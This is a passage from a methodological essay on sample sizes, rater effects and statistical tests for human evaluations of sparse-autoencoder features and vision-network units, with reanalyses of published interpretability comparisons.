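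Matching features from two SAEs is riskier than comparing two models on the same questions. Suppose 30% of the features in each dictionary have a counterpart in the other, and these shared features are equally coherent in both. B's overall 5-point lead then comes entirely from the other 70%, where B leads by about 7 points. A study of only matched pairs would find no difference, however precise it was. Researchers could also randomly sample the unmatched features and weight the two results by their shares of the dictionary, but most of the study would then be unpaired again.

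For paired data, *Science Prediction Universe* expresses the minimum detectable difference directly in terms of s_d, the standard deviation of the paired differences, and n, the number of pairs:

δ = 2.80 × s_d / √n

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares 78 pairs of AI configurations on shared tasks. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce several false positives, so the paper applies a correction. At the correction's strictest level, the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 4.26, which increases the required number of tasks by a factor of 2.3. The same factor applies to unpaired studies. A team comparing 13 SAEs with one another also makes 78 comparisons, and it would need about 1,500 features from each SAE instead of 650 to detect a 5-point difference at that level.

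### When there are only 20 concepts

Some methods produce a short list of perhaps 10 to 25 concepts instead of a dictionary of thousands. Raters can then judge every concept, so for a claim about that list, the researchers don't have to worry about an unlucky sample. If the full set contains N features and the study tests F of them, the variance of the mean is

(σ²_F/F) × (1 − F/N) + σ²_W/(FJ)

The first term is zero when F equals N. With ten judgments per feature, the correction would reduce the required sample from 650 features to about 570 for the 4,096-feature dictionary in Bricken and colleagues' main run. It would make almost no difference for a dictionary of 100,000 features.

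Detecting a 5-point difference between two complete lists of 20 concepts, with the same variances as before, takes 43 judgments of each concept. Collecting 30 or more judgments per item makes sense only in this kind of comparison.

| Concepts per list | Judgments per concept to detect a 5-point difference between the lists | Minimum detectable difference between methods, unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|
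| 10 | 86 | 38 points |
| 20 | 43 | 27 points |
| 25 | 35 | 24 points |

The last column is for a different claim, that one method is better in general. Suppose researchers base this claim on 20 concepts that each method produced from photographs of dogs. The methods would produce other concepts from photographs of ships, so the 20 from dogs are only a sample of what each method can find. If they behave like a random sample, the minimum detectable difference is 27 points even when all 20 are measured perfectly. It is probably larger, because concepts from the same photographs may have something in common and because samples this small require a stricter test. Running both methods on more sets of photographs would help, but recruiting more raters for the dog concepts would not.

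### What simulations of language evaluation found

Researchers who evaluate language models have studied the same trade-off, usually with texts as the items and ratings as the judgments. Their recommendations seem to conflict, largely because the researchers want to measure different things.

Card and colleagues surveyed 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a language processing conference, in which people had rated the output of a new model and an older one. 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. They then used several large datasets to estimate how much items and raters vary, and simulated experiments with those variances. Under the high-variance assumptions, which were typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low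 variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

The formula gives a similar result for the running example. With 100 features per SAE and three judgments of each, the minimum detectable difference is 15 points.

But the paper specifically recommends adding workers per item, while adding items helps more according to the formula. Much of this disagreement probably arises because the simulations, unlike the formula, allow workers to differ in how they respond to each model. An additional worker in the simulations therefore provides another judgment and also makes the result depend less on the tastes of a few people.

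In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated two models that try to reproduce human ratings. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ones, while B's were slightly distorted. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of responses per item within a fixed total, and tested whether A came out significantly better. Fewer items with more responses each, up to 100 or more, worked better when they measured mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the mean human rating. But when they measured the share of items on which A was closer than B to the human ratings, it was better to have more items with fewer responses each.

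When models are compared on absolute error, more responses per item help more than more items, because averaging across items doesn't cancel the noise. Suppose single responses to an item have a standard deviation of 0.3, model A is perfect, and model B's responses are 0.10 too high on average. With five responses per item from each model and from people, A's average error would be about 0.15 and B's about 0.17, because most of the apparent error is noise in the means. With 100 responses per item, the errors would be about 0.03 and 0.10. Adding items while keeping five responses for each would make the estimate of the 0.02 gap more precise but wouldn't make the gap larger.

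A comparison of mean accuracies doesn't have this problem, because errors above and below each feature's true accuracy cancel out over many features. But the result applies to studies that check how closely a language model reproduces people's scores for individual features. Such a study needs many judgments of each feature if it measures absolute error.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to answers in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". One measure was accuracy, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer as the majority of raters. Another was total variation, which compares the whole distribution of answers and so distinguishes an item on which raters split 60 to 40 from one on which they split 90 to 10. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings at which the difference between the models became significant, and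 how many of those ratings each item received.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were usually best. An exception was a question about jobs, which had 12 possible answers. The smallest total number of ratings that sufficed for that question included 100 ratings per item, probably because a single rating too often misses the most common answer when there are so many options.

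Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, later summarised these findings for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often not enough and that researchers often need more than ten. They also say that accuracy benefits more from additional items, but the finding about raters is easier to remember. A team that applied it to the comparison of A and B by collecting ten judgments per feature would need about 6,500 judgments per SAE, while three per feature would give the same power with 2,560.

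Two other studies support spreading judgments over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often repeated studies of machine translation would rank the systems in the same order. Rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how a whole panel of raters would answer from a few of their answers. In its three datasets, a second additional answer about the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed number of answers evenly over the items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 totals tested, and the difference was significant at 14 of them.

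Most of these simulations treat ratings of different items as unrelated, even when the same person gave them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using the data on toxic comments, in which the same people rated each batch of 20 comments. When they left out who gave each rating, their simulation needed 500 ratings to find a significant difference in accuracy. When they kept each batch together with its raters, it needed five times as many, or 2,500. One rating per comment was best in both cases.

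## How many different raters are needed, and which statistical test fits?

Two answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which is why the simulation that kept raters and comments together needed five times as many ratings. *Random effects structure in mixed-effects models* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with an imaginary test of two cat-food recipes. Each day for 28 days, one of seven cats eats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. The average is 107 grams per meal for one recipe and 93 for the other, and an ordinary t-test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09. This overstates the evidence for the more popular recipe, because a cat that likes it will probably eat more of it at each meal. Data on 56 meals from seven cats are therefore much weaker evidence about cats in general than data on 56 meals from 56 cats.

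Raters can have preferences too, but the formula for features and judgments assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. Suppose three people judge 1,000 features each, half from SAE A and half from SAE B, and no feature appears twice. That gives 1,500 features per SAE, and the formula requires 1,430 to detect B's 5-point lead with one judgment per feature. With only three raters, 1,500 may still not be enough.

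### Leniency cancels, preferences don't

The table shows the accuracies of three raters who each judged both SAEs. For simplicity, we assume they judged enough features that these accuracies are exact.

| Rater | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Ben | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Carla | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Mean | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

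Ben finds the intruder much less often than the other raters, but this lowers his scores for both SAEs, so the effect cancels when you subtract one score from the other. If Ben had judged only A and Ana only B, B would have led by 25 points. A rater's general leniency on a rating scale cancels in the same way.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the raters' disagreement about how much better B is. B's lead has a standard deviation of 5 points across the three raters, so the standard error of the mean lead is 5/√3, or 2.9 points. With three raters, a t-test needs a t value above 4.3 for significance at the 0.05 level, compared with 1.96 in a large sample, because three values give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary. The mean lead would therefore have to exceed 12 points. Here t is 1.7 and p is 0.23.

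If raters' leads vary this much in general, a study with three raters has only 18% power to detect a 5-point difference, even if each rater judges a million features. With unlimited judgments from each rater, 80% power requires 10 raters. It requires 4 raters if the standard deviation of the leads is 2 points, and 34 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

To include raters in the formula for the standard error, let R be the number of raters and σ_D the standard deviation of their leads:

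(standard error)² = σ²_D/R + 2(σ²_F + σ²_W/J)/F

The second part is the same as before. More features or judgments can reduce the first part only if new people provide them. The next table divides 3,000 judgments, one per feature, among different numbers of raters, with σ_D at 5 points. The fourth column shows how often a test that ignores raters would find a significant difference between two equally good SAEs. The last column shows the power of a t-test on the raters' leads to detect a 5-point difference.

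| Raters | Judgments each | Standard error | False positives, raters ignored | Power, raters included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 31% | 15% |
| 5 | 600 | 2.8 points | 23% | 27% |
| 10 | 300 | 2.4 points | 15% | 47% |
| 30 | 100 | 2.0 points | 8% | 69% |
| 100 | 30 | 1.8 points | 6% | 78% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.8 points | 5% | 81% |

Increasing the number of raters from 3 to 30 helps a lot, but increasing it from 100 to 300 hardly matters. The σ_D of 5 points is an assumption, and raters may well differ less on an intruder test than on a rating scale, because they don't decide what counts as correct. If σ_D were 2 points, ignoring the differences among three raters would produce 10% false positives instead of 31%.

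A pilot study can estimate σ_D by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the observed leads. An accurate estimate requires many raters because σ_D may add little to the spread. If each rater judges 50 features from each SAE, chance alone gives their leads a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and a true σ_D of 5 would raise this only to 10.8.

### Who and what is the conclusion about?

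Statisticians distinguish fixed factors from random ones. *Linear mixed-effects models for within-participant psychology experiments* gives the example of a study with French, German and English. Language is a fixed factor if the researchers care only about differences between these three languages, and a random factor if the three stand for languages in general.

Psychologists have long treated participants as a random factor. In 1973, Herbert Clark argued that they should treat the words in their experiments the same way, because another researcher would have picked other words. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) says that social psychologists still seldom did so almost forty years later. In *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation*, DeBruine and Barr (2021) imagine a study in which raters judge faces to test whether people born on even-numbered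 days look more trustworthy. With ten faces in each group, one group will probably contain a few more friendly faces by luck. Thousands of raters would agree on that difference, so a test that ignores the sampling of faces would show a highly significant effect of birthdays.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that when the sample of either participants or stimuli stays small, enlarging the other can raise power only so far. In one of its examples, eight stimuli are split between two conditions, and differences between stimuli account for 30% of the variance. The paper's formula implies that power to detect a medium-sized effect then can't exceed about 20%, however many people take part. The paper cites a field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli. Researchers who rate features themselves tend to have the opposite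 problem, with hundreds of features but only two or three raters.

A study can reasonably limit its claim to the raters it used. Radiology studies often face this choice because radiologists' time is expensive. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers (raters), and preferably more, to draw conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to them, which they consider a useful first step.

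Their worked example uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The aim is to detect a difference of 0.05 in a measure of diagnostic accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. With six readers, a new study would need scans from 170 patients, and with five it would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough. Treating the readers as fixed considerably reduces the number of patients needed.

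The choice between treating raters as fixed or random can also change a result. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* treated its five observers as fixed. When the researchers repeated the analysis with observers as a random factor, the advantage of a deep-learning method at full radiation dose was no longer significant on two questions about image quality.

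A study with two raters can honestly limit its claim to those raters if it states the limit wherever it makes the claim. "The two authors found B's features more coherent" is a fair summary of such a study, but "B's features are more coherent to humans" is not. Readers will tend to remember the broader claim anyway, so recruiting more raters seems better than relying on careful wording if the budget allows.

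### Which rater gets which features?

For *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) collected ratings of the coherence and repetition of news summaries written by four computer systems and by people. For each quality, 60 crowdworkers each rated 25 summaries on a seven-point scale. Steen and Markert then fitted a model in which raters can differ in harshness and in which system they prefer, and used it to simulate studies where all systems were equally good. Every simulated study had 100 articles and three ratings per summary, and only the total number of raters varied. With three raters, a t-test gave a false positive about 40% of the time instead of 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%.

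They then put the estimated differences between systems back into the simulation and switched to tests that account for raters. Power fell sharply when only a few people took part, even though the number of ratings stayed the same. The table for SAEs A and B shows the same pattern, but they based their estimates on actual raters.

The raters in the original study disagreed a lot about individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 for coherence. But when Steen and Markert split the data into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. A correlation over only five systems can easily be this high when some of their scores are far apart, but the averages were clearly much more reliable than the individual ratings.

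Steen and Markert recommend giving each rater a separate set of items, as do Judd and colleagues. For the same number of judgments, this gives more statistical power than having everyone judge the same items. Suppose 30 raters each judge 50 features from SAE A and 50 from SAE B. The standard error of the difference is 6.2 points if they all judge the same 100 features, but 2.0 points if they all judge different ones, which brings the total to 1,500 features per SAE. Researchers still need several raters to judge the same features to calculate reliability, but they can use a small random subset for this.

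Each rater should still judge both methods. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* tested this on existing ratings by professional translators of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese translation systems. For German, rankings were about twice as stable across simulated studies when one person rated every system's translation of a text as when the researchers assigned translations without constraint. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different texts, also helped a lot, though generally less.

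Features from SAEs A and B don't come in pairs the way translations of one text do, so only the weaker arrangement is possible, in which each rater judges equal numbers of features from A and B in mixed order. But when two methods explain the same neurons, the same rater can judge both explanations of a neuron.

Crowdsourcing platforms often let people do as many tasks as they like, so a few raters may do most of the work. If one of 30 raters gives half of all the answers and the others share the rest equally, the first part of the standard error is as large as with about four equally busy raters. In the translation study, equal shares made rankings more stable for German, but highly unequal shares made them more stable for Chinese. The Chinese raters agreed more about the overall ranking of the systems, even though they agreed less about individual texts, so it mattered less who did most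 of the rating. Researchers can't count on such agreement before a study starts, and capping the number of judgments per person is an easy precaution.

Published papers often don't contain enough information to check any of this. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, only 26 fully described how the researchers had assigned items to raters.

### A model of single answers

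A mixed-effects model can account for features and raters at the same time, even when raters judge different numbers of features. Let p be the probability that rater r finds the intruder for feature f. For right-or-wrong answers, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + u_r + v_r x + w_f

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 when p is 50%, 0.62 when it is 65% and 0.85 when it is 70%. Log-odds can take any value, so adding up several effects never produces a probability above 100%. The terms on the right are:

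- x is −½ for a feature from A and +½ for one from B.
- β₀ is the log-odds for an average rater and an average feature, midway between the two SAEs.
- β₁ is B's lead over A. The test asks whether it differs from zero.
- u_r is the rater's general accuracy compared with other raters. Ben's would be negative.
- v_r is the rater's preference, the amount by which B's lead is larger or smaller for this person than on average. Carla's would be positive.
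- w_f shows how easy the feature is compared with others from the same SAE.

β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects. The other three are random effects, which the model treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero, and the software estimates how wide those curves are. In the running example, β₀ is about 1.13, β₁ is 0.35 and w has a standard deviation of about 2. An average rater then finds the intruder for an average feature 72% of the time with A and 79% with B. For a harder feature from B (w = −1) and a skilled rater (u = 0.5) who leans slightly towards A (v = −0.2), the log-odds are 1.13 + 0.175 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 1, or about 0.71, which is a probability of 67%.

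The gap between 72% and 79% is larger than B's true lead of 5 points because those figures are for a feature of average difficulty. The choice of SAE makes little difference for features that nearly everyone gets right. Researchers should therefore average the model's predictions over all features and report the difference in percentage points as well as β₁.

This version also allows p to fall below the chance level of 20%. A better version for an intruder test would set p to 0.20 plus 0.80 times the formula's probability, with new coefficient values. For ratings such as "No", "Maybe" and "Yes", Steen and Markert's ordered version of the model has a separate threshold for each step on the scale.

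An analysis described as a mixed-effects model may still leave out v_r. Without it, the model allows Ben to be less accurate than Ana but assumes that B's lead is the same for both. Barr and colleagues found "catastrophically high" rates of false positives with models of this kind. Features need no such term here because each one belongs to only one SAE. But if several raters see the same trial of a feature, the model also needs a term for the trial.

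Software can't always fit a model with every term. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, which had 64 participants and 40 items per condition, the researchers had to drop some item terms before the model would fit. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues that the fullest model isn't always the best choice, because it can reduce power. In a comparison of SAEs, v_r should be one of the last terms dropped.

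Three raters are too few for a mixed model to estimate how much preferences vary from rater to rater. The estimate may well be zero, in which case the analysis ignores this variation. Even with reasonable samples, the p-values are approximate. The Psychonomic Society's *Putting p's into lmer* describes simulations in which common ways of calculating p-values for linear mixed models gave up to 8% false positives at the 5% level.

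### Simpler tests and the bootstrap

A t-test on per-feature scores is fine if nearly every judgment comes from a different person. If a few people each judge many features, the test doesn't account for their individual preferences, and false positives rise to the rates in the fourth column of the table of 3,000 judgments.

A t-test on the raters' leads has the opposite weakness. It works well if every rater has a separate set of features, because chance differences between the sets then show up as variation between raters. But if 30 raters all judge the same 50 features from each of two equally good SAEs, the test would report a significant difference about 60% of the time. One SAE's sample may happen to contain features that are easier for every rater, and the raters' agreement then counts as strong evidence that the SAEs differ.

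Some researchers run both tests and accept a result if both are significant. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that this is better than a single test but still gives too many false positives. If features and raters contribute equally to the standard error and there is little other noise, each test accounts for only half of the variance. Both tests are then significant about 17% of the time when there is no difference.

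The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated sampling from the data. When all raters judge the same features, it works like this:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw features from A and from B in the same way.
3. Calculate B's lead from the judgments of these raters on these features, counting a judgment more than once if its rater or feature appears more than once.
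4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the leads as the confidence interval.

Resampling only the features ignores differences in raters' preferences, and resampling individual judgments ignores differences among both raters and features. Resampling both raters and features tends to make the confidence interval somewhat too wide, because it counts the noise in individual judgments more than once. If each rater has a separate set of features, it is better to resample only the raters, keeping each rater's answers together.

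The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of raters. With three raters and very precise data, the 95% interval runs from the smallest of their three leads to the largest. It excludes zero whenever all three leads have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time even if there is no real difference. The false-positive rate is still roughly 15% with five raters and 10% with ten. For small groups, a t-test on the raters' leads is safer, provided the raters judged different features.

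### Training runs as a third sample

A comparison of methods has a further random factor, because each method could have produced other dictionaries. If an SAE's mean accuracy varies from one training run to another with a standard deviation σ_S, and researchers train K dictionaries per method, the squared standard error grows by

2σ²_S / K

Nobody knows σ_S for human scores, but suppose it is 3 points, as an example. With one dictionary per method, variation between dictionaries alone would contribute 4.2 points to the standard error. If the two methods were equally good on average, and researchers tested 1,500 features from one dictionary of each with plenty of raters, they would still find a significant difference about 46% of the time. Most of these findings would reflect a real difference between the two dictionaries, not between the methods.

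Someone choosing which of two published SAEs to download can treat those dictionaries as fixed and doesn't need to test others. A claim about the methods requires more than one dictionary from each, because researchers can't estimate σ_S from a single one. If σ_S is 3 points and there are plenty of features and raters, detecting a 5-point difference takes seven dictionaries per method. Researchers have to train the extra dictionaries, but they don't need more judgments, because they can spread the same number of features over all of them. The mixed-effects model gives each dictionary its own random term, just as it does each feature.

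### Several comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of five SAEs takes ten tests. If all five SAEs are equally good and researchers run each test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%. Independent tests would give 40%, but tests that share an SAE tend to produce false positives together.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would need p < 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. Suppose three new SAEs are each compared with an old one, and the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The first two differences are significant under Holm's method (0.012 < 0.017 and 0.020 < 0.025), but only the first is under Bonferroni, which compares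 all three p-values with 0.05/3.

To compare all pairs of methods, Steen and Markert used Tukey's adjustment, which accounts for the overlap between pairs. With five SAEs and a large sample, a difference must be 2.73 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant, and keeping 80% power takes about 62% more features. Researchers can avoid needing the extra features by naming one main comparison in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

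The same problem arises when researchers test features one by one. If raters were guessing on every one of 500 features, with ten judgments per feature, about 16 features would still get the five correct answers needed to count as significantly above chance. It would be a mistake to conclude that those 16 are the coherent ones.

### Claims of no difference

A non-significant result, such as those between image networks in the 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that two methods are about equally coherent, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The level is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

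Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 points, and a study of 50 features per SAE, with ten judgments of each feature, finds a difference of 1 point. The standard error is 6.4 points even if raters have no preferences, so the 90% interval runs from about −10 to +12. Because the interval extends past the margin in both directions, the study hasn't shown equivalence, although p is far above 0.05. If the SAEs are equal, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 710 features per SAE, slightly more than the 650 needed to detect a 5-point difference. If the true difference is 2 points, it takes about 1,420, because that difference is only 3 points from the margin.

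If B is cheaper to train, a team may only want to know that it isn't much worse than A. They can use a noninferiority test, which requires only that the lower end of the interval for B's lead be above −5 points. Hillis and Schartz include this test in their software.

Having few raters is as much of an obstacle to showing equivalence as to finding a difference. If one dictionary's lead over the other has a standard deviation of 5 points across three raters, the 90% interval for the average lead extends 8.4 points in each direction, even if the raters judge every feature in both dictionaries. That interval is too wide to fit inside an equivalence margin of 5 points.

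## What differences could the published comparisons have detected?

A study's minimum detectable difference depends on its design and on how much its features vary, but not on its result, so readers can estimate it after publication without mistakenly calculating power from the observed difference. The estimates below are for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that raters have no preference for one method over another, so the true minimums are probably somewhat larger.

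### Nine vision networks

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the units of large, recent vision networks are easier to interpret than those of smaller, older ones. A unit here is usually a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some shared a design but differed in training. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million photographs and another on 400 million.

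The researchers drew 84 units from each network, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so large layers counted no more than small ones. Each unit had ten different two-alternative trials, and three people answered each one. With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. A Conover test, which compares ranks instead of averages, found few significant differences among the 36 pairs of networks after Holm's correction.

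The smallest difference this design could detect depends on how much units differ within a network. The team's pilot study suggests a standard deviation of 0.15. With a mean accuracy of 80%, the within-unit variance is then 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.1375, and the standard error of the difference between two networks is

√(2 × (0.0225 + 0.1375/30) / 84) = 0.025

Multiplying by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable difference of about 7 points for a single comparison chosen in advance. When all 36 pairs are compared, the strictest step of Holm's correction requires p < 0.0014, which raises the multiplier to 4.04 and the minimum to about 10 points. These figures are for a test of averages, but the rank test should have similar power.

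| Standard deviation between units | One planned comparison | All 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 0.15 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 0.20 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 0.245 | 11 points | 16 points |

The standard deviation in the last row is the largest possible if the mean is 80% and no unit falls below 50%. The 0.15 is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a pilot with two networks in which the raters were the first authors and other members of their laboratory. Zimmermann and colleagues released all the crowdworkers' answers, so anyone can replace 0.15 with the actual spread for each network.

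A different group of workers also judged each network, so differences in workers' general accuracy don't cancel out when networks are compared. If workers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest difference a planned comparison could detect with 63 workers per network rises from 7 to about 9 points.

The team planned for a difference of 10 points, the smallest they consider important in practice. In the pilot, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images differed by that much. The power analysis gave 86 units per network for 95% power at the 1% level, which left room to correct for up to five tests. The team used 84 so that the trials divided evenly among the workers. But comparing every pair of nine networks takes 36 tests, and correcting for all of them lowers the power to detect a 10-point difference to about 77%.

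The pilot may also have exaggerated the difference. When the main study used synthetic reference images, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other network except GoogLeNet, the one it had differed from in the pilot. The lack of a significant difference from GoogLeNet isn't conclusive, since the study would miss a true difference of 10 points about a quarter of the time.

### What "no practically relevant difference" can mean

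Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that no practically relevant differences exist between any of the networks. The lack of significant differences isn't enough to support this. With a standard error of 2.5 points, two networks could differ by 8 points in the sample without the difference being significant after correction. The 90% interval for that difference would run from about 4 to 12 points, which includes differences they consider relevant.

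An equivalence test with a margin of 10 points could support the conclusion. The 90% interval extends about 4 points on either side of the observed difference, so two networks pass if they differ by less than about 6 points in the sample. The claim covers all nine networks, so the best and worst must be less than about 6 points apart. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the claim is supported only if every pair passes. The paper charts the nine averages and includes no equivalence test, but the released answers are sufficient to run one.

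A margin of 10 points is also wide for a test with two options. After correcting for guessing, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% means that raters recognise the right answer in 80% of trials instead of 60%. By the same reasoning, B's 5-point lead over A in the five-option intruder test would be only about 3 points on a two-option test, a difference that Zimmermann and colleagues would count as irrelevant.

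The conclusion also applies only to the easiest trials, in which people chose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. The team repeated the experiment on two of the networks, using less extreme photographs. Even slightly less extreme photographs reduced accuracy sharply with natural reference images, and brought it close to 50% with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. Two networks with equal accuracy on the easiest trials could therefore differ on harder ones.

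The study could have detected smaller differences between networks by spreading the same number of judgments over more units. Each network received 2,520 judgments, 30 for each of 84 units. Collecting five judgments for each of 504 units would have lowered the smallest detectable difference in a planned comparison from 7 points to about 4. But the team also wanted to measure individual units, and released the results as a dataset for developing automatic measures of interpretability. Thirty judgments per unit suit that purpose, since they give the unit scores a reliability of about 0.83 under the same assumptions.

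*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a later study, compared different kinds of feature within the same networks. Sixteen students without special knowledge of interpretability each spent about two hours rating SAE features and neurons with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The researchers had also rated features themselves and recruited the students to reduce their own influence on the results. If raters' preferences vary equally in both groups, variation among 16 raters adds only 56% as much to the standard error as variation among five.

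### Two studies of SAE variants

A Gated SAE uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs on the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The ordinary SAEs had 50% more features to make up for the extra computation that Gated SAEs need in training.

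Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia and seven judged 192 from Gemma, with one rating per feature. Each rating of a Gated feature was paired with the same rater's rating of an ordinary feature from the same layer and position in the network, giving 171 pairs. With "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" counted as 0, 1 and 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, equivalent to 6 or 7 features in every 100 changing from "No" to "Yes". A one-sided Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.060, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 0.26.

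The width of that interval implies a standard error of 0.079, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.079, or 0.22. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size, which is equivalent to changing 11 features in 100 from "No" to "Yes". Detecting a lead of 0.13 would take about 500 pairs.

The conclusion that Gated features are "at least comparable" is still well supported. The lower end of the 90% interval is about zero, so the study would pass a noninferiority test with almost any margin. The pairs also came from 27 combinations of model, layer and position, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

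On Pythia, the five raters may have differed in how much they favoured Gated features (p = 0.05). If all 12 raters were different people and this preference had a standard deviation of 0.2 across them, the smallest detectable difference for raters in general would be 0.27 instead of 0.22.

*Jumping Ahead* followed three months later and compared Gated SAEs with the TopK and JumpReLU variants. It left out the ordinary SAE, so it didn't retest the earlier result. The five raters gave 135 ratings per variant, each of a different feature. If the ratings varied as much as in the first study, they had a standard deviation of about 0.73, and the minimum detectable difference between two variants is

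2.80 × 0.73 × √(2/135) = 0.25

This is nearly twice the lead Gated SAEs had over ordinary ones. The paper reports confidence intervals for how often raters gave each answer, but no test of the difference. The claim that people find the variants "similarly interpretable" therefore rules out, at most, large differences. Each rater judged one feature from every SAE, so the researchers could have compared matched ratings, as the Gated SAE team did.

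*Jumping Ahead* also includes automatic scores for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, and reports a "small but notable improvement" from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of SAEs, repeats both the human and the automatic results and describes them as showing "little discernible difference". Both descriptions can be right, because 154,000 features are enough to detect differences too small to matter. *Gemma Scope* added no new human ratings, so the human evidence is still 135 ratings per variant.

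### Image concepts near the ceiling

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that extracts visual concepts from an image network. It cuts photographs of one category into pieces of different sizes, groups pieces that produce similar activations and discards the outliers. For police vans, the concepts included tyres and the police logo.

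Thirty people took an intruder test with six images per question. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used hand-labelled concepts. On average, participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled questions correctly. If the published margins are standard deviations across participants, this difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.04) in a test that ignores the choice of questions.

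The averages correspond to about 3 wrong answers out of 450 for ACE and 12 out of 450 for the hand-labelled concepts. A single confusing question that 12 people got wrong could account for all the errors on the hand-labelled concepts. If true accuracies vary between concepts with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, the minimum detectable difference with 15 concepts of each kind is about 6 points. ACE could not beat the hand-labelled concepts' 97% by more than 3 points, so this test had little chance of showing that ACE was better. It could have shown that ACE was much worse, and it did show that people see what ACE's pieces have in common. The study did not compare ACE with another extraction method.

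People agreed less when they had to name the concepts. In a second experiment, 30 people chose between four pieces of one ACE concept and four random pieces from the same category, and described their choice in one word. They picked the ACE concept 95.6% of the time, but on average only 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

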